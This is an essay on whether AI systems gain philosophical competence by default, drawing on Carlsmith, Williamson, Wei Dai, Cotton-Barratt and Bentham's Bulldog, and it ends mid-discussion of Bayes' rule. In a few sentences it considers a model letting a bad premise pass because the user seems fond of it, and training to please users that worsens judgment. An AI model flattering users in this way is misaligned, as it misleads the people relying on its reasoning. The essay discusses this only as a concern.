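# Does Philosophical Competence Come Automatically with General Reasoning Ability in AI?

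## What it would mean for philosophical skill to come automatically

Philosophical competence is skill at making progress on questions that have no agreed method and no available answers to check against. No experiment will settle whether people have free will or what makes an action wrong, yet some people clearly think about such questions better than others. How well AI systems will think about them is now a practical matter. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists several questions that we probably have to get right for the future to go well, including which beings deserve moral concern, what consciousness is, and how a rational agent should choose.

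Some people expect AI to acquire philosophical competence by default, without developers making a special effort to teach it or draw it out. They expect it to come with general capability, meaning the broad performance across mathematics, code, science and everyday knowledge work that large test suites measure. Others expect AI to become superb at science but stay mediocre at philosophy. The two camps sometimes misunderstand each other, partly because "philosophical competence" covers several abilities and "automatically" combines several claims.

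### The parts of the skill

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as conceptual if nobody can realistically access the true answer, no widely accepted method exists for resolving it, and people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Mathematical questions don't meet this definition, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof even when nobody has found one. Many real problems involve both kinds of question. For example, whether a voting system's rules contradict each other is a mathematical question, while whether they capture what people mean by "fair" is a conceptual one.

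Producing arguments is the most visible part of philosophical competence and the easiest to mistake for the whole. Judging arguments is a different ability, as an example from the dataset shows. Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never yield a conclusion about what someone ought to do, but this argument seems to derive such a conclusion: One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

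One critique in the dataset mistakenly objects that the opening premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better critique locates the "ought" in the claim that all of that person's beliefs are true, which amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three human experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, and the better one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, rated the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and gave a fluent justification.

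The example also requires the ability to notice confusion, because a good reader senses that something is wrong before they can say where. It illustrates why Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to grade than conclusions. People who will never agree about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, can often agree that a particular objection to it is relevant or confused.

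A competent reasoner must also withhold belief when the arguments leave a question open, and spread its confidence over the rival answers. Carlsmith points out that good policy may depend on AI systems doing this sensibly.

That leaves weighing premises and intuitions. A valid argument shows that anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise, but it doesn't show which to give up. The standard way to decide, at least in moral and political philosophy, is what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry describes as the "mutual adjustment of principles and judgments". A thinker starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is informed, calm and has no stake in the outcome. She looks for principles that would explain them, and when a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one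 or the other. Suppose she believes that one should always do the most good, then hears of a case in which pushing a man off a footbridge to his death would save five others. She can drop the principle, restrict it, or decide that her horror at pushing the man is an evolved reflex with no moral weight. In the narrow version of the method, she only makes her existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments against her own, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and every judgment is open to revision.

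Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nothing in this procedure makes the starting judgments credible, so its result could be a coherent fiction. Other critics add that two careful people can reach different equilibria, and so can one person at different times. Defenders answer that the method was meant only to justify beliefs, not to guarantee their truth. Brandt's objection has some force for AI because a system could make every adjustment flawlessly and still reach terrible conclusions because of its starting judgments.

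### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, supplies a small and precise example of a conceptual question. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would leave the other one behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry sets out the payoffs like this:

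| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two reasonable principles conflict in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but nearly everyone who one-boxes gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets a thousand.

Evidential decision theory and causal decision theory each turn one of these thoughts into a rule. Both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and they differ over which probabilities to use. An evidential theorist asks how likely each state of the world is *given that* the agent performs the act:

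EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works this through for an agent who is 95% confident that the predictor is right. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these payoffs, any accuracy above 50.05% favours one-boxing.

A causal theorist counts only what the act can cause. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so the probability *p* that it is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so two-boxing is better for every value of *p*.

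One-boxers object that if two-boxing is rational, two-boxers shouldn't end up poorer. Schwarz gives the standard reply, which is that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. The one-boxers were simply given better options. He also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. Some causal theorists concede that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction, but still maintain that taking only one box afterward is a mistake.

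Similar puzzles arise in more realistic cases. If two people in a prisoner's dilemma think so alike that each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's, an evidential decision theorist may tell them to cooperate, while a causal decision theorist tells each to defect. Two copies of one AI model would be in much the same position.

Experts remain split on Newcomb's problem. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, who know the arguments well, the figures were 73% and 21%. Someone testing an AI system can therefore check whether it correctly works out what each decision theory recommends in a given case, but not whether it favours the right theory.

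### Where a model's skills come from

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human writing, which includes a great deal of philosophy, good and bad. Cooper and colleagues infer that stronger models should have greater underlying philosophical abilities, but that getting models to use them, which researchers call elicitation, may take some effort.

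The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. This works best in verifiable domains, where a computer can check an answer easily and reliably, for instance by running code against tests. It accounts for much of the rapid progress of "reasoning" models in mathematics and programming. A computer cannot check an argument about free will in this way, so philosophy can benefit from this stage only through transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

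In preference training, people or other AI models judge which of two answers is better, and the score comes from their judgments. Judges can compare philosophical answers as readily as any others, so this stage trains models on philosophy directly, but it rewards whatever the judges like. Cooper and colleagues warn that heavy training to please users can worsen a model's judgment, and that safety training could make a model less able to question widely accepted ideas.

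### Three claims in one word

The claim that philosophical competence will come automatically may mean only that sufficiently advanced AI will eventually have it. Carlsmith accepts this much, writing that "we probably get Capability by default, eventually".

The claim that philosophical skill comes automatically may also mean that it will keep pace with science and technology, which is a much bolder claim. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) places the greatest danger from AI in the period of mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems have passed human level in important respects but not by an enormous margin. AI may by then have automated research to a superhuman standard in some fields but not others. Work on making AI more capable has clear metrics, but he suggests that safety work plausibly requires a kind of philosophical competence just to recognise which directions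 are safer. If he is right, AI could eventually develop philosophical skill automatically, but too late for the decisions that needed it.

Or it may mean that models will use the skill unprompted. A model might be able to spot a bad premise but let it pass because the user seems fond of it. Carlsmith separates the capability from the disposition to use it, and worries more about the disposition.

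### Weak and strong competence

Will Aldred, commenting on Cotton-Barratt's essay, challenged its remark that systems close to strong superintelligence would probably be philosophically competent "in some sense". In reply, Cotton-Barratt distinguished two kinds of competence. Weak philosophical competence is the ability to reason about complex questions that have empirical answers but can't practically be tested, where a clear framework can improve predictions. His main example is whether a planned AI system would do something that its makers, if better informed, would regard as terrible. Strong philosophical competence covers all philosophical questions, including metaethics (what moral claims are about, and whether any are true), where no observation seems to bear on the answer.

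Cotton-Barratt expects the weak kind to arrive before strong superintelligence, for two reasons. First, it would be useful for many tasks, and moderately superintelligent systems would probably recognize this. Second, developers could select for it by giving systems toy problems whose answers only the experimenters know and keeping the training methods that work best. The second reason fits "by default" a little less well, because someone has to set up the toy problems.

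Aldred pointed out that high-energy physics seems to satisfy the definition, even though a system could be superhuman at physics and hopeless at foreseeing what people would come to regret. Cotton-Barratt agreed that training in one such field needn't produce the general skill. If a system did well in several of these fields without being trained on any of them, he would take that as a sign that it had the skill. He made no prediction about strong competence. He thought he might be slightly more optimistic than Aldred that it would develop from weak competence, but he was "still pretty worried" that it wouldn't.

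### What the forecasters are forecasting

Aldred put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at "maybe 30 or 40%". The estimate assumes that developers have already succeeded at intent alignment, meaning they have built AI that tries to do what its operators want. "Competent" here means roughly that the system would not cause an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, through philosophical incompetence. Aldred credited the estimate mostly to the writings of Wei Dai, who has long been sceptical on this subject. Part of the evidence was the uneven performance of o1, an OpenAI model that was new in 2024 and is now far behind the most capable models.

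A public forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is more pessimistic. Aldred's 2024 question, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, was given a 27% chance of a yes in October 2024 and 11% around November 2025, with 44 forecasters taking part. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work.) Aldred advised treating the forecast with a lot of caution because the question is so unlike those Metaculus forecasters usually answer.

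Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?*, sounds more hopeful, giving "maybe 60% odds" that humanity could, at least in principle, create AI systems able to work out the correct answers to major moral questions. That estimate assumes enough effort and ingenuity, and it has no date. When asked how likely competence is by default, Adelstein gives no number and could see it "going either way".

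So the 60% and 30 to 40% estimates don't conflict. Adelstein asks about finding the right answers by any route, while Aldred asks whether AI will meet the lower standard of avoiding disaster without special help. The Metaculus question adds a deadline, and "solved" sounds like a higher standard than Aldred's.

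## The case that philosophy is ordinary reasoning

People who expect philosophical skill to arrive with general capability usually think that philosophy is less special than it looks. The fullest defence of that idea comes from the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson, who was working on it in the 2000s, long before anyone argued about large language models. He calls it anti-exceptionalism about philosophy: philosophy differs from other disciplines no more than they differ from one another. As an argument about AI, it goes roughly like this:

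1. In its methods, philosophy is no further from the sciences than the sciences are from one another.
2. General training will produce AI systems that can do the sciences, including mathematics.
3. A system that can do all of them can also do one more discipline whose methods are no more distant.
4. Therefore, general training will produce AI systems that can do philosophy.

Williamson's work supports premise 1. Premise 3 is about how AI systems generalise, so someone could reject it while accepting everything Williamson says about philosophy.

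### Soup bowls and stopped clocks

Philosophers rely heavily on imaginary cases, which makes their methods look unlike anyone else's. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, uses a counterexample adapted from Bertrand Russell against the once-popular theory that knowledge is justified true belief. A woman looks at a clock and concludes that it is 3 o'clock. She is right, and she has no reason to distrust the clock, but it stopped exactly 48 hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, yet the standard verdict is that she doesn't know the time. If that verdict is correct, the theory is false.

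Some philosophers credit such verdicts to a special faculty of rational intuition, and others distrust them for the same reason. Williamson (2005) argued in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking* that no special faculty is involved. People constantly judge counterfactual conditionals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Anyone can tell that dropping a full soup bowl would have made a mess. They suppose that the bowl fell and use what they know about soup to imagine what would follow. People reach the verdict on the clock in the same way, by judging that if someone read the time off a clock like that, she wouldn't know what time it was.

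Williamson used to put his lecture audiences into a real case of this kind. He would explain that he wasn't using PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint talk had been a disaster. Later he admitted that he had lied and had never given one. His listeners' belief that he had never given a successful PowerPoint talk was true and justified, but it wasn't knowledge, because it rested on a falsehood. They could judge this real case with the same ability they would have used on an imaginary one.

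He also argues that creatures that choose between actions need to judge what each would lead to, but would gain little from a faculty useful only for philosophy. He extends the account to judgments about what is possible or necessary. In the standard logic of "would have" conditionals, something is impossible exactly when a contradiction would follow from it, and necessary exactly when its negation is impossible. Anyone who can reason about what would have happened can therefore, in principle, also reason about what could or must be so.

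Critics doubt this extension because experience with falling soup seems a poor preparation for knowing what holds in every possible circumstance. Some suspect that Williamson's account still relies on a special ability under another name. The clock case is less open to these doubts, since judging it doesn't require such sweeping knowledge.

Williamson's later work raises another problem for the AI argument. He now thinks we judge conditionals using a heuristic, a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes fails. He suggests that philosophical paradoxes in general come from such shortcuts, much as visual illusions come from shortcuts in the visual system. For example, the rule that a heap minus one grain is still a heap works well in daily life, but applying it 9,999 times to a heap of ten thousand grains implies that a single grain is a heap. If he is right, ordinary reasoning produces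 philosophical errors as well as knowledge. Surveys that compare different groups' judgments won't reveal an error that everybody makes, and an AI system that reasons as people do could make it too.

### The supposed differences from science

Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, examines the alleged differences between philosophy and science one at a time. The obvious one is that philosophers don't run experiments, but Williamson answers that mathematicians don't either, and he considers mathematics the most rigorous science of all. Mathematicians have proofs, but these start from first principles that nobody has proved. Russell concluded in 1907 that we accept those principles because we can see that their consequences are true, much as physicists come to accept a general law. This kind of reasoning is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Williamson thinks philosophers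 can compare theories in the same way, favouring general principles that are simple and explain a lot.

People also complain that science makes progress and philosophy doesn't. Williamson thinks they have an outdated picture of science as a hunt for laws without exceptions. Biologists mostly build models. For example, to understand why species tend to have two sexes rather than three, they can work out how a three-sex species would reproduce and see what goes wrong. Philosophers have built models too, and computer scientists and economists now use their logical systems for reasoning about what one person knows about another's knowledge.

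The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different worry, that if philosophers start from intuitions, their conclusions will be no more reliable than those intuitions. Williamson (2019), in *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology*, objects that his critics haven't made clear what an intuition is. If it is any judgment made without conscious reasoning, then recognizing a chair counts as one, and so does knowing that 2 + 2 = 4. Philosophers, he says, may start from anything that people know, including the results of the sciences. This is a good answer to the charge that philosophy rests on a peculiar kind of evidence, but it helps less with Newcomb's problem, where people who agree on all the facts still disagree about what to do.

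In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, Williamson grants that philosophers use more elaborate thought experiments than scientists do and argue more in ordinary language. He calls philosophy a very old science that is still very immature. But by "science" he means any systematic inquiry, including history, and he admits that on this definition the claim "is not very demanding". Calling philosophy a science therefore does little to show that AI will be good at it. A theologian could also describe theology as a systematic inquiry that seeks knowledge through the gradual work of many scholars, but that would not be a reason to expect AI to settle soon whether God exists.

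### Applying the view to AI

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out what Williamson's view would mean for AI. If the methods of philosophy largely overlap with those of science, an AI system that can do science should also be able to do philosophy. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, without needing rare visionaries, many copies of an AI system could work on its subproblems in parallel.

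Williamson himself qualifies the point about small contributions. In Liu, Wen and Ren's *Foundations and Extensions of Logic* (2026), an interview with him, he says that a discipline in which every article was revolutionary would make no useful progress. But he also says that while most published logic adds at least a little, other branches of philosophy may contain papers that would have been better left unpublished. Small contributions add up only if somebody can tell the good ones from the bad, so a million AI-written papers on free will could easily leave the subject worse off.

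The overlap in methods is also of limited help. When developers train a model on mathematics, a program can check whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. But Williamson compares philosophy with choosing first principles, which no program can check. One of his examples is the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove it nor refute it. A proof checker can confirm their results, but it can't determine which further axiom to adopt. An AI system might therefore become very good at proving theorems without improving at the part of mathematics that most resembles philosophy. It might also improve at both, but only tests of actual systems can show that.

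The LessWrong post concludes that Williamson is less likely to be right than the sceptic Wei Dai, though a shorter version six months earlier leaned the other way. Williamson is fairly hopeful about AI. He told Liu and colleagues in a 2025 interview that AI could already imitate a moderately competent professional philosopher, and that he expected things to be very different in five or ten years. He guessed that a system able to discuss philosophical issues and also produce real proofs and mathematical models might already work at the level of a really good philosopher.

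If Williamson is right about thought experiments, philosophy doesn't depend on a faculty that machines must lack. Anyone who predicts AI that is very good at science but bad at philosophy has to explain the gap. The explanation may well be that there is nothing to check philosophical answers against, and Williamson's account of human methods doesn't rule that out.

### Dai's request for a formal theory

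In a comment on the LessWrong post, Dai asked why, if philosophy is just one more science, people understand its nature so much less well than that of other sciences. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics. Natural science has Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes the method as starting from a mixture of all the probability distributions a computer could calculate and updating it by Bayes' rule as data come in. Simpler hypotheses get more weight at the start. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but it is a precise account of ideal learning from evidence.

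Dai says nothing even remotely like this exists for philosophy, and has been writing about such puzzles since at least *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). Dai also thinks the lack has practical consequences, because people's better understanding of mathematics and science than of philosophy lets them formalise those subjects, make faster progress in them and build AI that is good at them.

The history of science weakens this last claim. Physicists made great progress for three centuries before Ray Solomonoff published anything, so a discipline can do very well without a formal account of its methods. AI developers can't run Solomonoff induction, yet they have taught models a great deal of science through text and problems with checkable answers. Dai grants that the existing formal theories are far from perfect. The answers Solomonoff's theory gives, for instance, depend on an arbitrary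 choice of programming language, though less so as data accumulate.

Dai could reply that the difference between science and philosophy goes deeper than formal theory. Scientists had a decent working idea of what made a good experiment long before anyone wrote down an ideal of induction, but philosophers have no equally clear idea of what makes a philosophical argument succeed. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, proposes candidate definitions of philosophy and wisdom, hoping to provide guidelines for good philosophical reasoning and a way to tell whether an attempt at it has worked. The essay won a prize in a competition on automating philosophy and wisdom, but its candidate definitions are far less exact than Bayes' rule.

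Dai's challenge leaves open the possibility that AI can learn philosophy through practice, as people do. But it suggests that if an AI system reached a startling conclusion about ethics, there would be no agreed standard for judging its reasoning.

### A skill that evolution never rewarded

Writing as Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein argues from the one case we know of in which a process with other aims produced philosophers:

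1. Natural selection rewarded reproduction. It never rewarded true philosophical beliefs.
2. It nevertheless produced general reasoning, which has given people some philosophical knowledge.
3. Building superintelligence will also require general reasoning.
4. So AI systems may well gain philosophical knowledge even if nobody trains them for it.

Solving Newcomb's problem never gave anyone a reproductive advantage. The dispute is over whether anyone has solved it, or knows the answer to any comparable question. Adelstein's examples of philosophical knowledge vary a lot in difficulty. Most people would agree that we know the universe didn't spring into existence five minutes ago with false signs of age, although no observation could rule it out. But Adelstein also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads,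 they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin was fair. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Adelstein is a thirder about the Sleeping Beauty problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that people easily get stuck in wrong answers in philosophy, and cites stubborn thirders as an example. No experiment can decide between them, so neither confident opinion is much evidence that general reasoning finds philosophical truth.

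A more modest version of the premise, that philosophers have learned that some attractive theories fail, holds up better. One of Adelstein's examples is logical positivism, whose supporters held that a meaningful statement must be either true by definition or empirically verifiable, a principle that is itself neither. Williamson regards this as a symptom of a larger failure, because the positivists never worked out which method of verification was supposed to give most ordinary sentences their meaning. The stopped clock example also undermined the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Our ancestors gained no evolutionary advantage from recognizing the flaws in either theory.

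Adelstein considers the objection that humans know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes. If what is right is whatever we would value after ideal reflection, we should expect to have some insight into it. But the existence of God and the nature of time don't depend on our attitudes, so any knowledge of them needs another explanation.

Another objection is that AI may lack something evolution gave us. A system that can't feel pain might not be able to see what is bad about it. Adelstein replies that models will pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and that if philosophy requires consciousness, we should build conscious AI to do it. Adelstein also expects developers to aim at good philosophy far more directly than evolution did. These are reasons to be hopeful about AI philosophy, but the last two don't support the claim that competence comes by default,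 because building a conscious AI or training a model specifically to philosophise would take special effort.

Adelstein concedes that careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more coherent, which won't help if it started from the wrong ones. Brandt made the same objection to reflective equilibrium. The human case shows that philosophical ability can emerge without being the target, but it is a single case with mixed results, so it is limited as a guide to AI. Humans worked out quantum mechanics but still disagree about Newcomb's problem. If AI follows the human pattern, it may acquire philosophical ability as a by-product and still be much worse at philosophy than at science.

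### Better than humans at everything

A much shorter argument relies on the meaning of "superintelligence":

1. A superintelligence is better than the best humans at every intellectual task.
2. Philosophy is an intellectual task.
3. So a superintelligence is better than the best humans at philosophy.

The conclusion follows only because the definition already contains it. If a company built a system better than any human scientist, engineer or military strategist, but no better at ethics than a middling graduate student, it wouldn't have built a superintelligence under this definition. This isn't reassuring, because the argument gives no reason to think that such a system won't arrive first and make important decisions for years before anyone builds one that is better at ethics.

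Under a looser definition, a system is superintelligent if it beats humans at nearly every task that people will pay for. The company's system would then qualify, but the conclusion would no longer follow, since philosophy might be one of the exceptions. Cotton-Barratt's worry about the period of mild to moderate superintelligence concerns the order in which abilities will arrive, which neither definition specifies.

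The argument needs separate evidence that people can build a system that meets the strict definition. Williamson offers some reasons to think they can. He told Liu and colleagues that someone who saw only brain scans might wonder how such an organ could be intelligent, so he doesn't see why it should matter that computers use circuits instead of flesh and blood. He also thinks that philosophy is too difficult for humans and that we shouldn't expect to be the best in the universe at it. Bentham's Bulldog would also be surprised if AI could not, in principle, surpass human philosophers.

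This is a reasonable case that AI will eventually become competent at philosophy, which Carlsmith thinks is probable. But if Williamson is right about how bad humans are at philosophy, being better than us is a low standard. Adelstein expects that even with AI systems somewhat sharper than the best living philosophers, humanity would probably lose most of the future's potential value, because some of the questions that matter are so hard.

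### Philosophy as clearing up confusion

So far, every argument has treated philosophy as a search for answers. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophers should instead clarify language and free people from the confusions it causes. On that view, AI may be doing well already:

1. The proper work of philosophy is to clarify and criticise what people say.
2. Language models already do this well, and their developers have commercial reasons to keep improving them at it.
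3. So models are already close to philosophical competence, and will get closer without special effort.

The way people use the models provides some evidence for the second premise. In a speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker says he routinely uses AI to clarify his views in theoretical philosophy and to work out arguments. But fluent clarification can be wrong. Claude Opus 4 did badly at the kind of work this view assigns to philosophers when it endorsed the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

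Williamson rejects the first premise. In *Summary of "The Philosophy of Philosophy"* (2009), he denies that we can explain philosophical knowledge by reinterpreting philosophical questions as questions about words or concepts. In *Doing Philosophy*, he goes further and says that the tradition of treating philosophers as mere tidiers of other people's ideas has "gone bankrupt". Political philosophers, for example, want to know what justice is, and they can't learn that from a definition.

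He also argues, in his interview with Filosofisk supplement, that clarification is never as neutral as it is made out to be. Someone clarifying a concept may insist that a speaker must mean either A or B when there is a third possibility. Diagnosing a confusion means accusing someone of a particular error, and people can dispute whether it is an error.

Newcomb's problem shows how this could happen with AI. A model might tell a puzzled user that "rational" can mean either "likely to go with a good result" or "likely to cause a good result", and that the puzzle disappears once she picks a meaning. This answer takes a disputed position, though it sounds like a helpful clarification. Many decision theorists think there is a real question about which kind of reasoning should guide her choice, and she still has to decide how many boxes to take.

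The argument does make it likely that models will learn by default to notice when someone has conflated two ideas. This is one useful part of philosophical competence, and people will pay for it, so developers will try to supply it. Clarity about the word "suffering" could help a government decide how to treat animals or AI systems, but the government would still have to decide how much their suffering matters.

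## The case that philosophy needs judgment that general training does not supply

The main case against expecting philosophical skill by default comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who moved from cryptography to philosophy and AI safety. He argues mainly that people make slow progress on confusing questions by a method that nobody can state. If so, nobody can program the method, train a model for it directly, or confirm that a model has learned it.

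Understanding the method would mean solving what Dai calls metaphilosophy, the problem of what people are doing when they do philosophy. In June 2026, the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai on topics including whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of the most advanced systems will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

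### A method that nobody can state

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) describes philosophy as what people do when they have a question and no established way of answering it. For example, someone who learned her morals from dealing with other people might be asked whether insects deserve moral concern. She could apply her usual rules, but she may instead notice that she doesn't know whether they still hold, feel confused, and start to think. Dai contrasts this with the machine learning systems of the time, which tended to give more or less random answers when a case was unlike their training data.

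One commenter thought confusion was less mysterious than Dai made it sound. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times will be almost certain that it always does. If it then lands tails, she will spread her confidence over several explanations, and she would be wise to change her bets until she learns more. A program could do the same. But she already knows roughly what the possible explanations are, whereas people who are confused about consciousness may never have thought of the right answer, so they can't assign it a probability.

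Dai suspects that philosophy is a completely general way of solving problems, but a very slow one. People have worked on some philosophical questions for thousands of years without settling them. A proof can end a mathematical argument, but philosophers can always answer one objection with another. Dai compares the process to an imaginary computer, described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its answers. It solves a problem if it eventually settles on a correct answer, but nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is final. For example, many philosophers thought the theory that knowledge is justified true belief was safe until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963.

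Philosophy's record of answering questions looks worse than it is, because people tend to stop counting a question as philosophy once somebody finds a good way to answer it, as happened with physics. This doesn't help much with AI, though, since the questions Dai worries about still have no good method.

Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, reports little progress on metaphilosophy after roughly ten years of interest in it. Dai also describes the positions of four acquaintances, one of whom expected that making AI philosophically competent wouldn't be very hard and had an idea for doing it, but was too busy to publish it. So few people have worked on metaphilosophy that their failure is weak evidence of how hard it is.

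AI systems often learn from examples what nobody can write down as a complete set of rules, such as how to recognize a face or write a natural-sounding sentence. Philosophical skill may be similar. In a post excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not know about. He thinks this makes human prose better evidence of careful thought than a model's. A commenter replied that newer models are rather good at grasping what a writer was trying to say, which suggests they have picked up some of these sensitivities.

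Nobody can state the method philosophers use, but this is only a weak reason to expect models to lack it without Dai's separate argument that human writing leaves out part of what philosophers do. The harder problem is how to tell whether a model has the method.

### Recognizing a good philosopher

One commenter on Dai's 2019 essay proposed testing models of philosophical reasoning much as developers test a face-recognition system on photographs of people whose names they know. Developers would build better and better models and compare them with one another and with human reasoning that the models hadn't learned from. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. Dai answered that the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems, and nobody would test for this because nobody would yet know those problems existed.

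Scientific tests can have gaps of this kind too. But a scientist with a blind spot will often make a prediction that fails, which lets her or a rival look for the cause, while a philosopher may never get such a warning.

Judging a philosophical argument can be like judging a chess move. To be certain that a move is the best one, a player would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on, which is as hard as finding the best move. Similarly, whether an argument succeeds depends on whether its defenders can answer every objection, including ones that nobody has thought of. Chess programs still became far better than people because every game has a clear result that can be used to improve the program, but debates about free will don't produce such a result.

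Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful, because people can usually recognize better philosophy than they can produce. It is easier, for example, to see that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher than to do philosophy at his level. Human philosophers could therefore grade models slightly better than themselves, those models could grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward good reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views. When Adelstein discussed such schemes on a Forethought podcast, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough.

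His doubt seems reasonable. Readers who admire Parfit have had decades of criticism by other philosophers to help them. A model grading its successor would have less help, and if it favored elegant but shallow arguments, it could pass that bias on to every later generation. The plan also takes special effort, so even if it worked, it wouldn't show that competence comes by default.

Readers already have trouble judging difficult passages written by AI. A commenter on the Daily Nous post gave Claude a half-written paper and found some of the reasoning it produced hard to follow. The commenter had no confidence that this reasoning made sense, but had always assumed that a hard passage by a human author was worth the effort. If AI philosophy becomes much deeper than ours, we will need some way to tell whether a passage we can't follow is deep or nonsense.

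### Coherent but wrong

Even a flawless reasoner could be wrong about philosophy, because reasoning may only remove conflicts among beliefs. Brandt made this objection to reflective equilibrium. Bentham's Bulldog makes it by imagining an ideal utilitarian and an ideal Kantian, and considers the possibility that neither is the better philosopher.

Suppose a utilitarian and a Kantian are asked about a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. The utilitarian believes that only total well-being matters, so she concludes that the surgeon should do it if nobody will ever find out and the killing has no other bad effects. She explains her horror as a useful reflex that misfires in this case. The Kantian believes that nobody may use a person merely as a means, so he concludes that the surgeon must not do it, even if the organs could somehow save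 a million people.

Neither of them has contradicted themselves, but they can't both be right about the surgeon. Another hundred years of thought might only make them better at defending their views. An AI system could be as careful as either of them and still give terrible advice, depending on its starting assumptions.

Adelstein replies that people know many things that consistency alone can't establish, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old. Whatever lets us know such things might also help an AI system. Just as anyone who understands enough biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, a good enough philosopher might be able to see that certain moral theories are true.

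The five-minute universe example shows that good reasoners can share a correct starting point. But almost everybody starts out believing that the past is real, while equally clever people start out with different beliefs about the surgeon. The comparison with biology has a similar weakness, because biologists could examine fossils and living species, and no such evidence will show whether the utilitarian is right.

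Adelstein also suggests that AI may start with better intuitions than ours. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make that mistake. This would help with many questions, such as how to divide a health budget. It would help less with the surgeon case, because the Kantian refuses to let numbers decide it. The utilitarian sees that refusal as neglect of scale, while the Kantian thinks the utilitarian has misunderstood what a person is. A developer who trained a model to be more sensitive to numbers, believing this corrected an error, would be taking the utilitarian's side.

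### Choices that intelligence may leave open

So far, the worry has been that a good reasoner might start from the wrong beliefs. A more radical possibility is that intelligence leaves some choices open, as many AI safety researchers already think it does for goals. They call a system's final goals a free parameter, meaning that a very capable mind could pursue almost any goal, so developers have to find a way to instil the one they want. Some doubters suspect that the same is true of a system's prior beliefs, its decision theory and its standards for a good philosophical argument.

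A prior is the degree of belief that someone has in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule says how evidence E should change the odds on hypothesis H:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

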